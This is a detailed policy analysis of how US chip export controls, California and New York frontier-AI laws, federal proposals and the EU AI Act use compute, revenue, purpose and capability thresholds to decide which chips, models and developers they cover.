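BIS has since regulated more than processing speed. In December 2024 it added controls on certain high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. In January 2025 its AI Diffusion Rule combined hardware limits with a compute threshold. The rule required licences worldwide for advanced chips and for the weights (the learned numerical values) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed most of it in November 2026.

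In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export some faster chips to China, and began reviewing applications case by case. Baker McKenzie (2026) lists Nvidia's H200 among the eligible products. The Compute Law Blog gives the cut-offs as a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is under both, at about 15,800 and 4,800, although its TPP is more than three times the figure that put the A100 under control in 2022. Chips that meet these cut-offs still need a licence, because the cut-offs only determine how officials review the application.

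The applicant must also have an independent laboratory in the United States check the chips' technical capabilities before each shipment, and must list remote users from China and several other countries (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)).

### Renting chips abroad and the November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid every chip limit by renting hardware in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia, and using it from China. BIS issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

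Some of the rules already depended on more than a chip's location. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports May guidance confirming that the 2023 licence requirement applied to exports to foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. But the requirement covered exports of chips, and a customer renting computing power in another company's data centre received none.

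The new rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. About 760 H200s have a combined TPP of 12,000,000.

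The requirement also applies when a data centre changes its customers after the chips arrive. Operators already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. Qualifying American-owned buyers are exempt from this last requirement.

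BIS reversed the approach to clusters in its 2006 formula and now adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work over a network. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. That is lawful, and probably what BIS wants if it gives an accurate count of what those customers use. The linking provision is meant to stop operators from defeating the limit by dividing one customer's chips between sites that still work together. The rule seems to let a customer rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected data centres, though it would be hard to train one large model that way. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding sites together to be key issues.

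### From a chip's speed to a model's training compute

A chip limit restricts the rate of computation, so it slows a training run without capping the total compute used. The November limit of 12,000,000 TPP, for example, corresponds to 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. A customer running at half that peak would need about 309 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and about eight and a half years to reach California's 10^26.

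Counting total operations avoids the problem that clusters caused for MTOPS, because a developer's operations add up the same way on one machine or ten thousand, but short numbers can still distort the count. TPP adjusts for the length of the numbers, so a chip that performs twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones gets the same score for both. California's threshold counts operations regardless of length, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could double its count in the same time on the same chips without necessarily getting a model twice as good. BIS abandoned MTOPS partly because of a similar distortion.

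The steady rise of the MTOPS limit is a weaker guide to how compute thresholds should change. Officials raised it largely because they could not control a product sold all over the world. A law that requires a developer to test its own model can still be enforced when other developers reach the same level of compute, so its threshold does not have to rise for that reason.

Regulators can also verify a chip's speed more easily than a model's training compute. Every copy of a chip has the same specified speed, and a laboratory can test a sample before sale. A regulator cannot work out how much compute a developer used by examining the finished model. This also makes it harder to notice when a developer designs around a compute threshold. Nvidia had to advertise the A800's reduced link speed to sell the chip, so BIS could see how the company had responded to its rule, but a developer that keeps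 its training compute under a threshold doesn't need to tell anyone.

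## American AI laws that count training compute

American laws on advanced AI mainly use training compute to decide what they cover, although outsiders find it hard to verify how much compute a developer has used. The threshold of 10^26 FLOP first appeared in a presidential order in 2023 and is now in the laws of California and New York. Legislators have rewritten the text around that number several times, each time changing which models and companies the law covers.

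### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 2023 contained two definitions of a "dual-use foundation model". The main one, based largely on capability, covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons. It also covered models that "could be easily modified" to do so, which meant a developer could not avoid the order by leaving out a small final round of training.

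The order required the Commerce Department to turn this description into technical conditions and update them regularly. Until it did, an interim threshold covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that the most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or less. The general threshold therefore covered no existing model and was aimed at the next generation.

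The reporting duties applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" these models, so the order combined intent, capability and inputs. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

### "Or" and "and" in California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent disasters. The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if it met either of two conditions:

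- the developer had trained it with more than 10^26 operations; or
- the developer had used enough computing power that the model "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as one trained with that much in 2024.

Because of the word "or", the performance condition could only add to the models the bill covered. The drafters wanted to keep covering powerful models even as better methods reduced the compute needed to train them. But the clause fixed the comparison at 2024 performance, so the bill would have covered more and more ordinary models as they reached that level, including cheap ones from small companies. The clause also made coverage depend on a forecast, as "reasonably anticipated" does in the pathogen rules, and developers would have made that forecast about their own models.

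Opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final text dropped the performance condition. It covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. Since a model had to meet both conditions, the cost condition could only reduce the number of models covered.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* argues that the $100 million cost floor made no immediate difference because training with 10^26 operations already cost more than that, but that falling prices might later have removed many models from the law's scope. Another estimate from mid-2024 put the training cost at about $70 million. At that cost, the floor would have excluded some models from the start.

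The bill required developers to calculate the cost from average market prices for cloud computing when training began. A company could not have fallen below the cost threshold by owning its chips or negotiating a discount, though it would still have assessed the cost itself. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A year later, Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations in its definition of a frontier model but has no cost floor or performance condition. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much computing power.

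SB 53 applies a revenue test to the developer instead of a cost test to the model. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model and report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Only large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. An earlier draft set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and legislators raised it to address opponents' concerns (California State Assembly (2025)).

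Revenue is a reasonable proxy for a company's ability to pay for compliance, but a poor one for danger. A laboratory that spends billions of investors' money and sells nothing does not count as "large", however capable its model is. A fast-growing company takes on the heavier duties only in the year after its revenue passes $500 million. Counting affiliates' revenue does prevent a large company from avoiding those duties by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with little revenue.

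The original bill for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, published by the New York State Senate, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, as well as models distilled from them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

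Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definitions almost word for word, including the $500 million revenue test. Some duties differ, such as New York's 72-hour deadline for developers to report a serious incident and its exemption for academic research at the state's accredited universities.

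The table applies the different versions to four imaginary general-purpose models. It uses SB 1047's compute threshold for the period before 2027.

| Model | SB 1047, May 2024 | SB 1047, final | Original RAISE bill | SB 53 and RAISE now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP, $30 million, performs like a 10^26 model of 2024 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $60 million | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
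| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, $200 million | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 10^25 FLOP, $8 million, distilled from the $200 million model and nearly as capable | Probably covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

The May 2024 draft only "probably" covers the distilled model because its test depended on what the quantity of computing power could be expected to achieve, and much of this model's ability comes from the model it was distilled from. New York gave up the only clause that dealt with distillation directly when it adopted California's definition. Companies can now follow a single standard in both states, but a developer can also use the same technique to avoid both laws.

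### Fine-tuning and borrowed models

Both laws are stricter about fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model. The compute count covers the first training run as well as later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) and other material changes to the model. A developer therefore cannot avoid either law by stopping at 9 × 10^25 FLOP and counting later training separately.

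The wording is harder to apply when one company fine-tunes another's model. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) thinks the statute seems to add the two companies' compute together. Curl's example is Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of open-weight models. If Airbnb fine-tuned a large enough Qwen model for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer, and it might not know, because Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used. But if the law does not add the totals, companies could build products on open-weight models with near-frontier abilities and face little oversight.

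The definition of a frontier developer offers some support for excluding Airbnb. It refers to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that each company counts only its own. However, the same sentence refers back to the definition of a frontier model, which counts the original training run toward the total, so neither reading is clearly right.

SB 1047 had avoided this uncertainty with a separate threshold for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a covered model created a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. An ordinary business adapting a model for its customers would have been far below both figures.

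Curl suggests counting all the compute behind a model but limiting the law to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. Curl also suggests counting the parent model's compute when a developer uses distillation. That would restore much of what New York removed, though a developer that distils another company's model may be unable to find out the parent model's total compute.

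### How many models and developers are covered

Neither state requires developers to publish a model's training compute, so outsiders have to estimate how many models pass 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's database includes publicly announced models that are notable, for example because they are widely used or expensive to train. To find models with undisclosed compute above the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI relied partly on evidence of capability, searching public leaderboards for models that scored as well as ones known to have passed that threshold.

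Few models were covered in 2025. Epoch AI dates the first to February, and *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, an explainer on SB 53, counted three, all from OpenAI or xAI. Brookings estimated that the law covered five to eight companies, but also said that no existing model had passed 10^26. Both can be true because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a covered model. But the claim about existing models conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3.

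There seem to be projections for 2026 but no published count. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI projected about 10 models above 10^26 operations by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. It estimated the size of the largest training run from trends in spending, chip prices and training time, then assumed that the compute used for other models, relative to the largest run, would be distributed much as it had been since 2010. Varying the assumptions about investment growth and the breadth of competition gave a range of about 10 to 80 models by 2027.

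These figures do not match what the laws regulate. Epoch AI counts a base model and its later versions once, but the statutes require a new report for a "substantially modified version". Epoch AI also leaves out models that companies keep secret, although both laws cover the developers of those models. The number of developers should grow more slowly than the number of models, since the same few companies train many of the models.

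New York may produce the first official count of large frontier developers. From 2027, they must file a disclosure statement to operate in the state, and the responsible office must publish a list of those that have filed. The list will include only companies that accept that the law covers them.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

SB 53 and the RAISE Act set criteria for the model first and then for its developer's revenue. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, argue that a law should start with the company instead. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

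Their case rests partly on risks that do not come from any single model, so duties attached to one model would not address them. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also combine a highly capable model that knows little about biological weapons with a weaker one that knows a lot.

A model-based law must also define when a changed model counts as a new one. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update their models, so a strict definition would require a report after every small adjustment, while a loose one could miss an important change. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, covered companies would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities they had found, and report big decisions in between, so the law would not need to define a new model.

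They reject dangerous capability as the trigger for a different reason. If a law applied only to developers whose models had shown dangerous abilities, developers would have an incentive not to look for them. A spending trigger applies whether or not the company looks. They also expect the leading companies and their budgets to change more slowly than the models, which would make the law easier to keep up to date.

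Many American banking rules already depend on the size of the bank, because financial products change quickly and their safety depends on how the bank operates from day to day. Regulators approve medicines one by one because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after the manufacturer ships it. AI models are more like financial products in this respect, since developers keep changing them and users keep finding ways around their safeguards.

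The $1 billion threshold still measures inputs, but in dollars rather than FLOP. It also depends partly on intent, because it counts only spending on research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of building models that can do a wide range of intellectual work. A company near the threshold could describe a project as narrower than it was, or record research costs as ordinary product engineering. The word "foreseeable" limits the first tactic, but auditors would have to detect the second.

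Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company might divide its research spending among several legal entities so that none reached $1 billion. They reply that courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as a single company in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. This reply is convincing, and the affiliate clause in SB 53 works in much the same way.

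They concede more to the other objection, that dangerous abilities may spread to cheaper models from companies well below the threshold. They argue that the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules, but admit that they have no very good answer for the other companies. Their proposal therefore suits a law for monitoring the most advanced work much better than one for preventing a particular danger wherever it arises.

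They also suggest a compromise in which training one model with more than 10^26 FLOP would subject all of a developer's risky activities to regulation. SB 53 partly matches this approach. One qualifying model makes a company a frontier developer, but most of the resulting duties still concern its frontier models.

### The California working group's four kinds of threshold

SB 53's opening findings credit the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Newsom had asked for advice. The group's June 2025 report compared four possible bases for a threshold.

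| What the threshold measures | Example | When the answer is available | The group's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Before training | Generally undesirable |
| The cost of development | Training compute | As an estimate before training | Do not use alone; best as a first filter |
| The model | Results of tests for dangerous abilities | After development | Promising, if people can agree on which tests to trust |
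| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | After release | Promising, but the developer may not have the data |

The group's main advice was to choose a threshold that matches the law's purpose. An exemption meant to help start-ups can use head count or revenue, while a law against misuse should use a threshold based on what models can do. The group also asked how early people can know whether a threshold has been met, how easily they can measure this, and whether anyone outside the company can check it.

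It objects to thresholds based on the developer because a company's size reveals little about its AI. DeepSeek had shown that a small company could build an influential model, while a huge company in another industry might only be experimenting with the technology. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger counts only spending on AI, so it avoids the problem with large companies in other industries but not the problem with small developers.

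SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that exceed thresholds for both training compute and revenue, two measures that the group distrusted individually. Requiring both exempts a supermarket chain that is only trying out AI, but a small laboratory with a dangerous model can also avoid those duties by falling below either threshold. The legislature acknowledged this in its findings, writing that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed".

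### Who may change the number

The working group wanted governments to be able to change both the metric and the threshold. Under SB 53, only California's Legislature can change either. An earlier draft let the state's attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power in September 2025.

Every year, the California Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions to the Legislature. It must consider how early, how simply and how verifiably people can apply a definition, criteria that closely follow the working group's three questions. The department took public comments until 1 June 2026. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the state's register of agency reports does not yet list them as filed (State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

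The statute allows the department only to recommend changes to the definition, although Curl says the department can update it. If the Legislature acted on the first report in its 2027 session, the change would normally take effect in January 2028. Epoch AI's median projection is that the compute used in the largest training run will grow 4.6-fold a year, so the largest run could be almost five times as big by then.

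New York's office can also recommend changes, starting in 2028, and has a general power to make rules to implement the Act. It probably cannot use that power to replace the 10^26 threshold, which the statute sets, but it might be able to clarify which computation counts, for example when a company builds on someone else's model.

California's *SB 1047* would have been more flexible because it would have required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model each year by regulation. The agency could have changed the compute thresholds, but changing the $100 million cost floor would have required a new statute.

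A federal agency can usually make rules faster than Congress can pass laws, but the process is still slow. The agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, take public comments, respond to them, publish the final rule and wait at least 30 days before it takes effect. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* estimates that the process up to the final rule takes several months to several years. For important rules, a White House review typically adds several months. An agency can skip steps for "good cause", as BIS did in October 2023 when it waived the waiting period for part of its chip rules, and Congress can shorten the process by statute.

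The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* made new agency definitions easier to challenge. Under the earlier doctrine of Chevron deference, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. They now accept the agency's reading only if they independently conclude that it is the best one.

A dispute over electric motors shows the difference. Congress told the Energy Department to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department interpreted the term to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and upheld the department's definition because it was reasonable. Today a court would compare the two definitions and choose the one that fits the statute better.

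Suppose Congress had enacted the May 2024 version of SB 1047, which covered models expected to match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. An agency might calculate that 3 × 10^25 operations were enough to match that model in 2027 and publish this figure as the new threshold. Unless the statute clearly allowed the agency to set thresholds, a developer could ask a court to reject the new one.

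Congress can avoid this problem by explicitly authorising an agency to define "frontier model". But if it authorises changes only to the compute threshold, the agency may be unable to act when a new kind of system becomes dangerous with little training compute. A very broad authorisation may not be clear enough under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022. The doctrine requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. A court might doubt that a general power to set "technical conditions" lets an agency replace a compute threshold with a capability test and bring a whole industry under a licence requirement.

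The safest wording would therefore list the measures the agency may use, such as compute, spending and test results, and state that the agency may switch between them. These doctrines apply to federal agencies, but California and New York courts have their own rules for state agencies.

### Triggers in the federal proposals

Congress has not passed a comparable law for frontier models. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, uses the same threshold as the states, 10^26 operations. Before releasing a system above that threshold, its developer would have to take part in an Energy Department programme that tests what the system can do. Compute would determine which developers must take part, much as the California working group recommended.

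Other proposals rely less on a fixed compute threshold. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a "dynamic definition" based on capabilities relevant to the risks. It worries that legal definitions of frontier models will otherwise diverge. A dynamic definition would keep the law closer to its purpose, but companies would have less warning about whether the law covered them.

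The executive branch has been considering a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that makes binding rules under government supervision. A proposal in Lawfare would require all frontier developers to follow the body's rules. Whoever created the body would still have to define a frontier developer, and companies outside that definition would be exempt.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation for frontier laboratories. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make a laboratory wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Because the delay depends on a new model's capability relative to earlier ones, it would not become obsolete as fast as a fixed threshold. But a laboratory could avoid the delay by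 improving its models in small steps, unless the law compared each model with the last one that had gone through the wait.

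## The European Union's AI Act: intended purpose and a compute presumption

The European Union's AI Act uses intent, capability and compute. It classifies AI systems as high-risk largely by what their provider intends them to do. A provider is whoever develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act classifies general-purpose models as carrying systemic risk by how capable they are, and it presumes that a model is capable enough once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Unlike the thresholds in California and New York, this one can be contested. A provider can try to show that its model does not belong in the class, and the European Commission can add models that used less compute.

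### High-risk systems and their purpose

An AI system can qualify as high-risk under the Act in two ways. The first applies to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as machines and lifts, if the AI is a safety component and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. The second applies to uses listed in Annex III, in fields such as education, employment and policing. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), each Annex III entry describes a purpose, a capability, a user and the people affected. Purpose usually determines whether a system is covered. The employment entry, for example, covers systems "intended to be used" to recruit or select people.

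The same software can therefore be high-risk or not. A program that summarises documents is not high-risk when sold as an office tool, but it is when sold to employers for ranking job applications. Sales material counts as evidence of purpose, as do instructions and technical documentation, so a company cannot safely tell regulators one thing and customers another, as Tesla's critics accused it of doing with design intent. The company can keep the program out of the high-risk class by consistently describing it as an office tool, even if it suspects that some employers will use it to rank applicants. The Act calls such use "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Providers of high-risk systems must plan for such misuse, but it does not make a system high-risk.

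Under Article 25, anyone who changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. An employer that turns the office tool into a system for ranking applicants therefore becomes its provider. So does a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on one. The original company is then no longer the provider, but it must give the new one documentation, information about known faults and access for testing. It can avoid this obligation by clearly specifying, for example in the terms of sale, that customers are not to turn its product into a high-risk system. A customer that does so anyway can then have the provider's duties without the information needed to carry them out.

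Providers also decide for themselves whether their systems are exempt. A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* notes that the EU has not presented a specific method for calculating risk. The provider must record its assessment before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the assessment. This process resembles the negative attestations in the American pathogen rules, but without the random audits. Authorities can still fine a provider that misclassified a system to escape the rules.

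### How the 2026 Digital Omnibus changed these definitions

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since July 2026, delayed the high-risk rules. They will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026.

The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. According to the preamble, the provider determines this purpose. Software used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency or user assistance does not qualify.

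This change alone would have let manufacturers avoid the rules by relabelling their software, but the definition still covers any component whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. A new paragraph in Article 6 repeats this. A lift company could describe its software as a way to shorten waiting times, but the software would still be a safety component if a fault could open the doors between floors.

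Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. The failure test supports this view for safety components, since many products that were covered before will remain covered. The test also prevents a manufacturer from using a product description to decide whether its product is covered.

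The Omnibus similarly combined purpose and capability when it banned "nudification" apps, which produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, providers may not sell a system whose intended purpose is to make such images. They also may not sell one whose design makes the images a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, whatever purpose the provider states, unless it has adequate safeguards.

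### Why general-purpose models needed their own chapter

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by level of risk, which in practice meant by use. Large language models did not fit this scheme because they have no single intended purpose. One model can summarise contracts, write software and mark exams, and its provider may not know which of these a customer will use it for. A law based on purpose could treat every such model as high-risk because some of its uses are, or treat none as high-risk because the provider intended no particular use. It could also leave all the duties with the company that built the final application, which usually knows little about how the model works.

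During the negotiations, the Council and the Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models. Article 3 defines these by capability, as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it doesn't provide a test. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission said it was not feasible to list the abilities and tasks that would qualify a model. It instead uses an indicative criterion that a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or generate images or video from text.

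The Act's preamble suggests that models with at least a billion parameters are general enough to count as general-purpose, so the Commission looked at eight models of about that size. Their training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission's consultation draft had proposed a lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the threshold after removing from its sample several models that universities and non-profits had trained purely for research.

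A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even though it meets the criterion. A model that does not meet the criterion still counts as general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of tasks. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models.

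### From high-impact capabilities to 10^25 FLOP

Providers have heavier duties if their model carries systemic risk. They must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Under *Article 51* of the Act, a model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

A model has these capabilities if it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission expects the required level to change as models improve. SB 1047's May 2024 draft instead fixed the level at 2024 performance.

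The standard for high-impact capabilities changes over time and can't be applied by calculation, so Article 51 presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will, which may be before training starts. The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the estimation method.

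*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that to be classified as posing systemic risk, a model must both have high-impact capabilities and present a systemic risk as Article 3 defines it. That definition requires a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is classified as soon as it has the capabilities. The main difference is that the provider must then prove that the risk is absent.

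### Contesting the presumption

A provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. It would usually argue that the model is not among the most advanced despite its compute, perhaps because the training was inefficient or the model is specialised. It should supply test results, or forecasts if training is not finished, and the Commission strongly advises it to also describe the model's size, data and training methods. The arguments must be strong enough to "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so a provider at 1.2 × 10^25 has an easier case than one at 10^26.

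A provider can also argue that its model presents no systemic risk despite being highly capable. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason, because in its view the risk remains and the provider has to keep managing it. Executive Order 14110 likewise did not exempt models because they had safeguards, but the nudification ban exempts a system with adequate safeguards if its provider intended it for another purpose.

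Contesting the classification does not suspend the duties, so a provider cannot delay them with a weak argument. The duties end when the Commission informs the provider that it has accepted the provider's argument. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or the original information proves misleading, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

### Designation below the threshold

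The Commission can also act first, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for it to consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- training compute, or a substitute such as cost, time or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output;
- test results, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
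- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end-users.

The criteria mix inputs, capabilities and deployment, and the Act does not weight them. The date the duties start depends on how a model enters the class.

| Route | Who acts first | When the duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | The provider, by notifying | When the model meets the condition |
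| More than 10^25 FLOP, but the provider failed to notify | The Commission, by designating the model | When the model met the condition, with a possible fine |
| Equivalent capabilities or impact under Annex XIII | The Commission, by designating the model | When the Commission informs the provider |

A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider an Annex XIII designation after six months, but only for new reasons.

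*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biological model that designs proteins, because of properties other than compute, including its unusual inputs and outputs. ESM3's developer trained it with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The Commission would first have to find that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, which may be difficult because the Commission's guidelines count generating language, images or video as signs of generality and treat models built only for physical systems or weather as too narrow. Executive Order 14110 would have covered ESM3 automatically under its lower threshold for biological models.

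### What counts as training compute

For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission wants providers to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities before release. This includes the main training run, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data (training material that another model writes). If the provider generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100.

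Providers may leave out computation used for safety tests, failed experiments, recalculations done only to save memory, and auxiliary models such as those that score another model's answers. They also need not count computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data or to train a parent model used for distillation. All operations count equally, however many bits their numbers use, as in California.

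Suppose a provider trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text. The provider also uses a model with 300 billion parameters to generate 6 trillion tokens of synthetic text, and trains the smaller model on the best 1 trillion. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
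| Training on ordinary text | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Generating the synthetic text | 2 × (3 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^12) | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| Training on the selected text | 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^12 | 0.4 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 10.3 × 10^24 |

The total is just above 10^25 FLOP, so the provider must notify the Commission. If the provider published the synthetic text before making the estimate, it could leave out the second step and report 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP for the same model. But competitors could then train on the text too.

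Under the 30% margin of error, a provider could honestly estimate its training compute at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and therefore not notify the Commission, even though the true figure was above the threshold.

### Modified models and the one-third rule

The Commission treats everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run begins as part of the same model, so a provider cannot restart the compute count by calling an updated version a new model.

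A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider of that model only if the modification significantly changes its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. This is clearer than California's law, which leaves open how to treat companies that modify others' models.

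The coding model used as an example earlier had 300 billion parameters and took 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the limit for modifying it is a third of that, or 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A software company that fine-tunes it on 1 trillion tokens uses 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 4% of the original, and does not become a provider. It would reach the limit at about 8.3 trillion tokens. If the developer had not disclosed the original figure and the company could not find or estimate it, the limit would be a third of 10^25 FLOP instead, and the company would become a provider at about 1.9 trillion tokens.

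A company that uses more compute than the limit to modify a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties for that class and must notify the Commission. If it passes the limit when modifying any other model, its duties cover only its changes. The Commission admits that few modifications currently use this much compute, and its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

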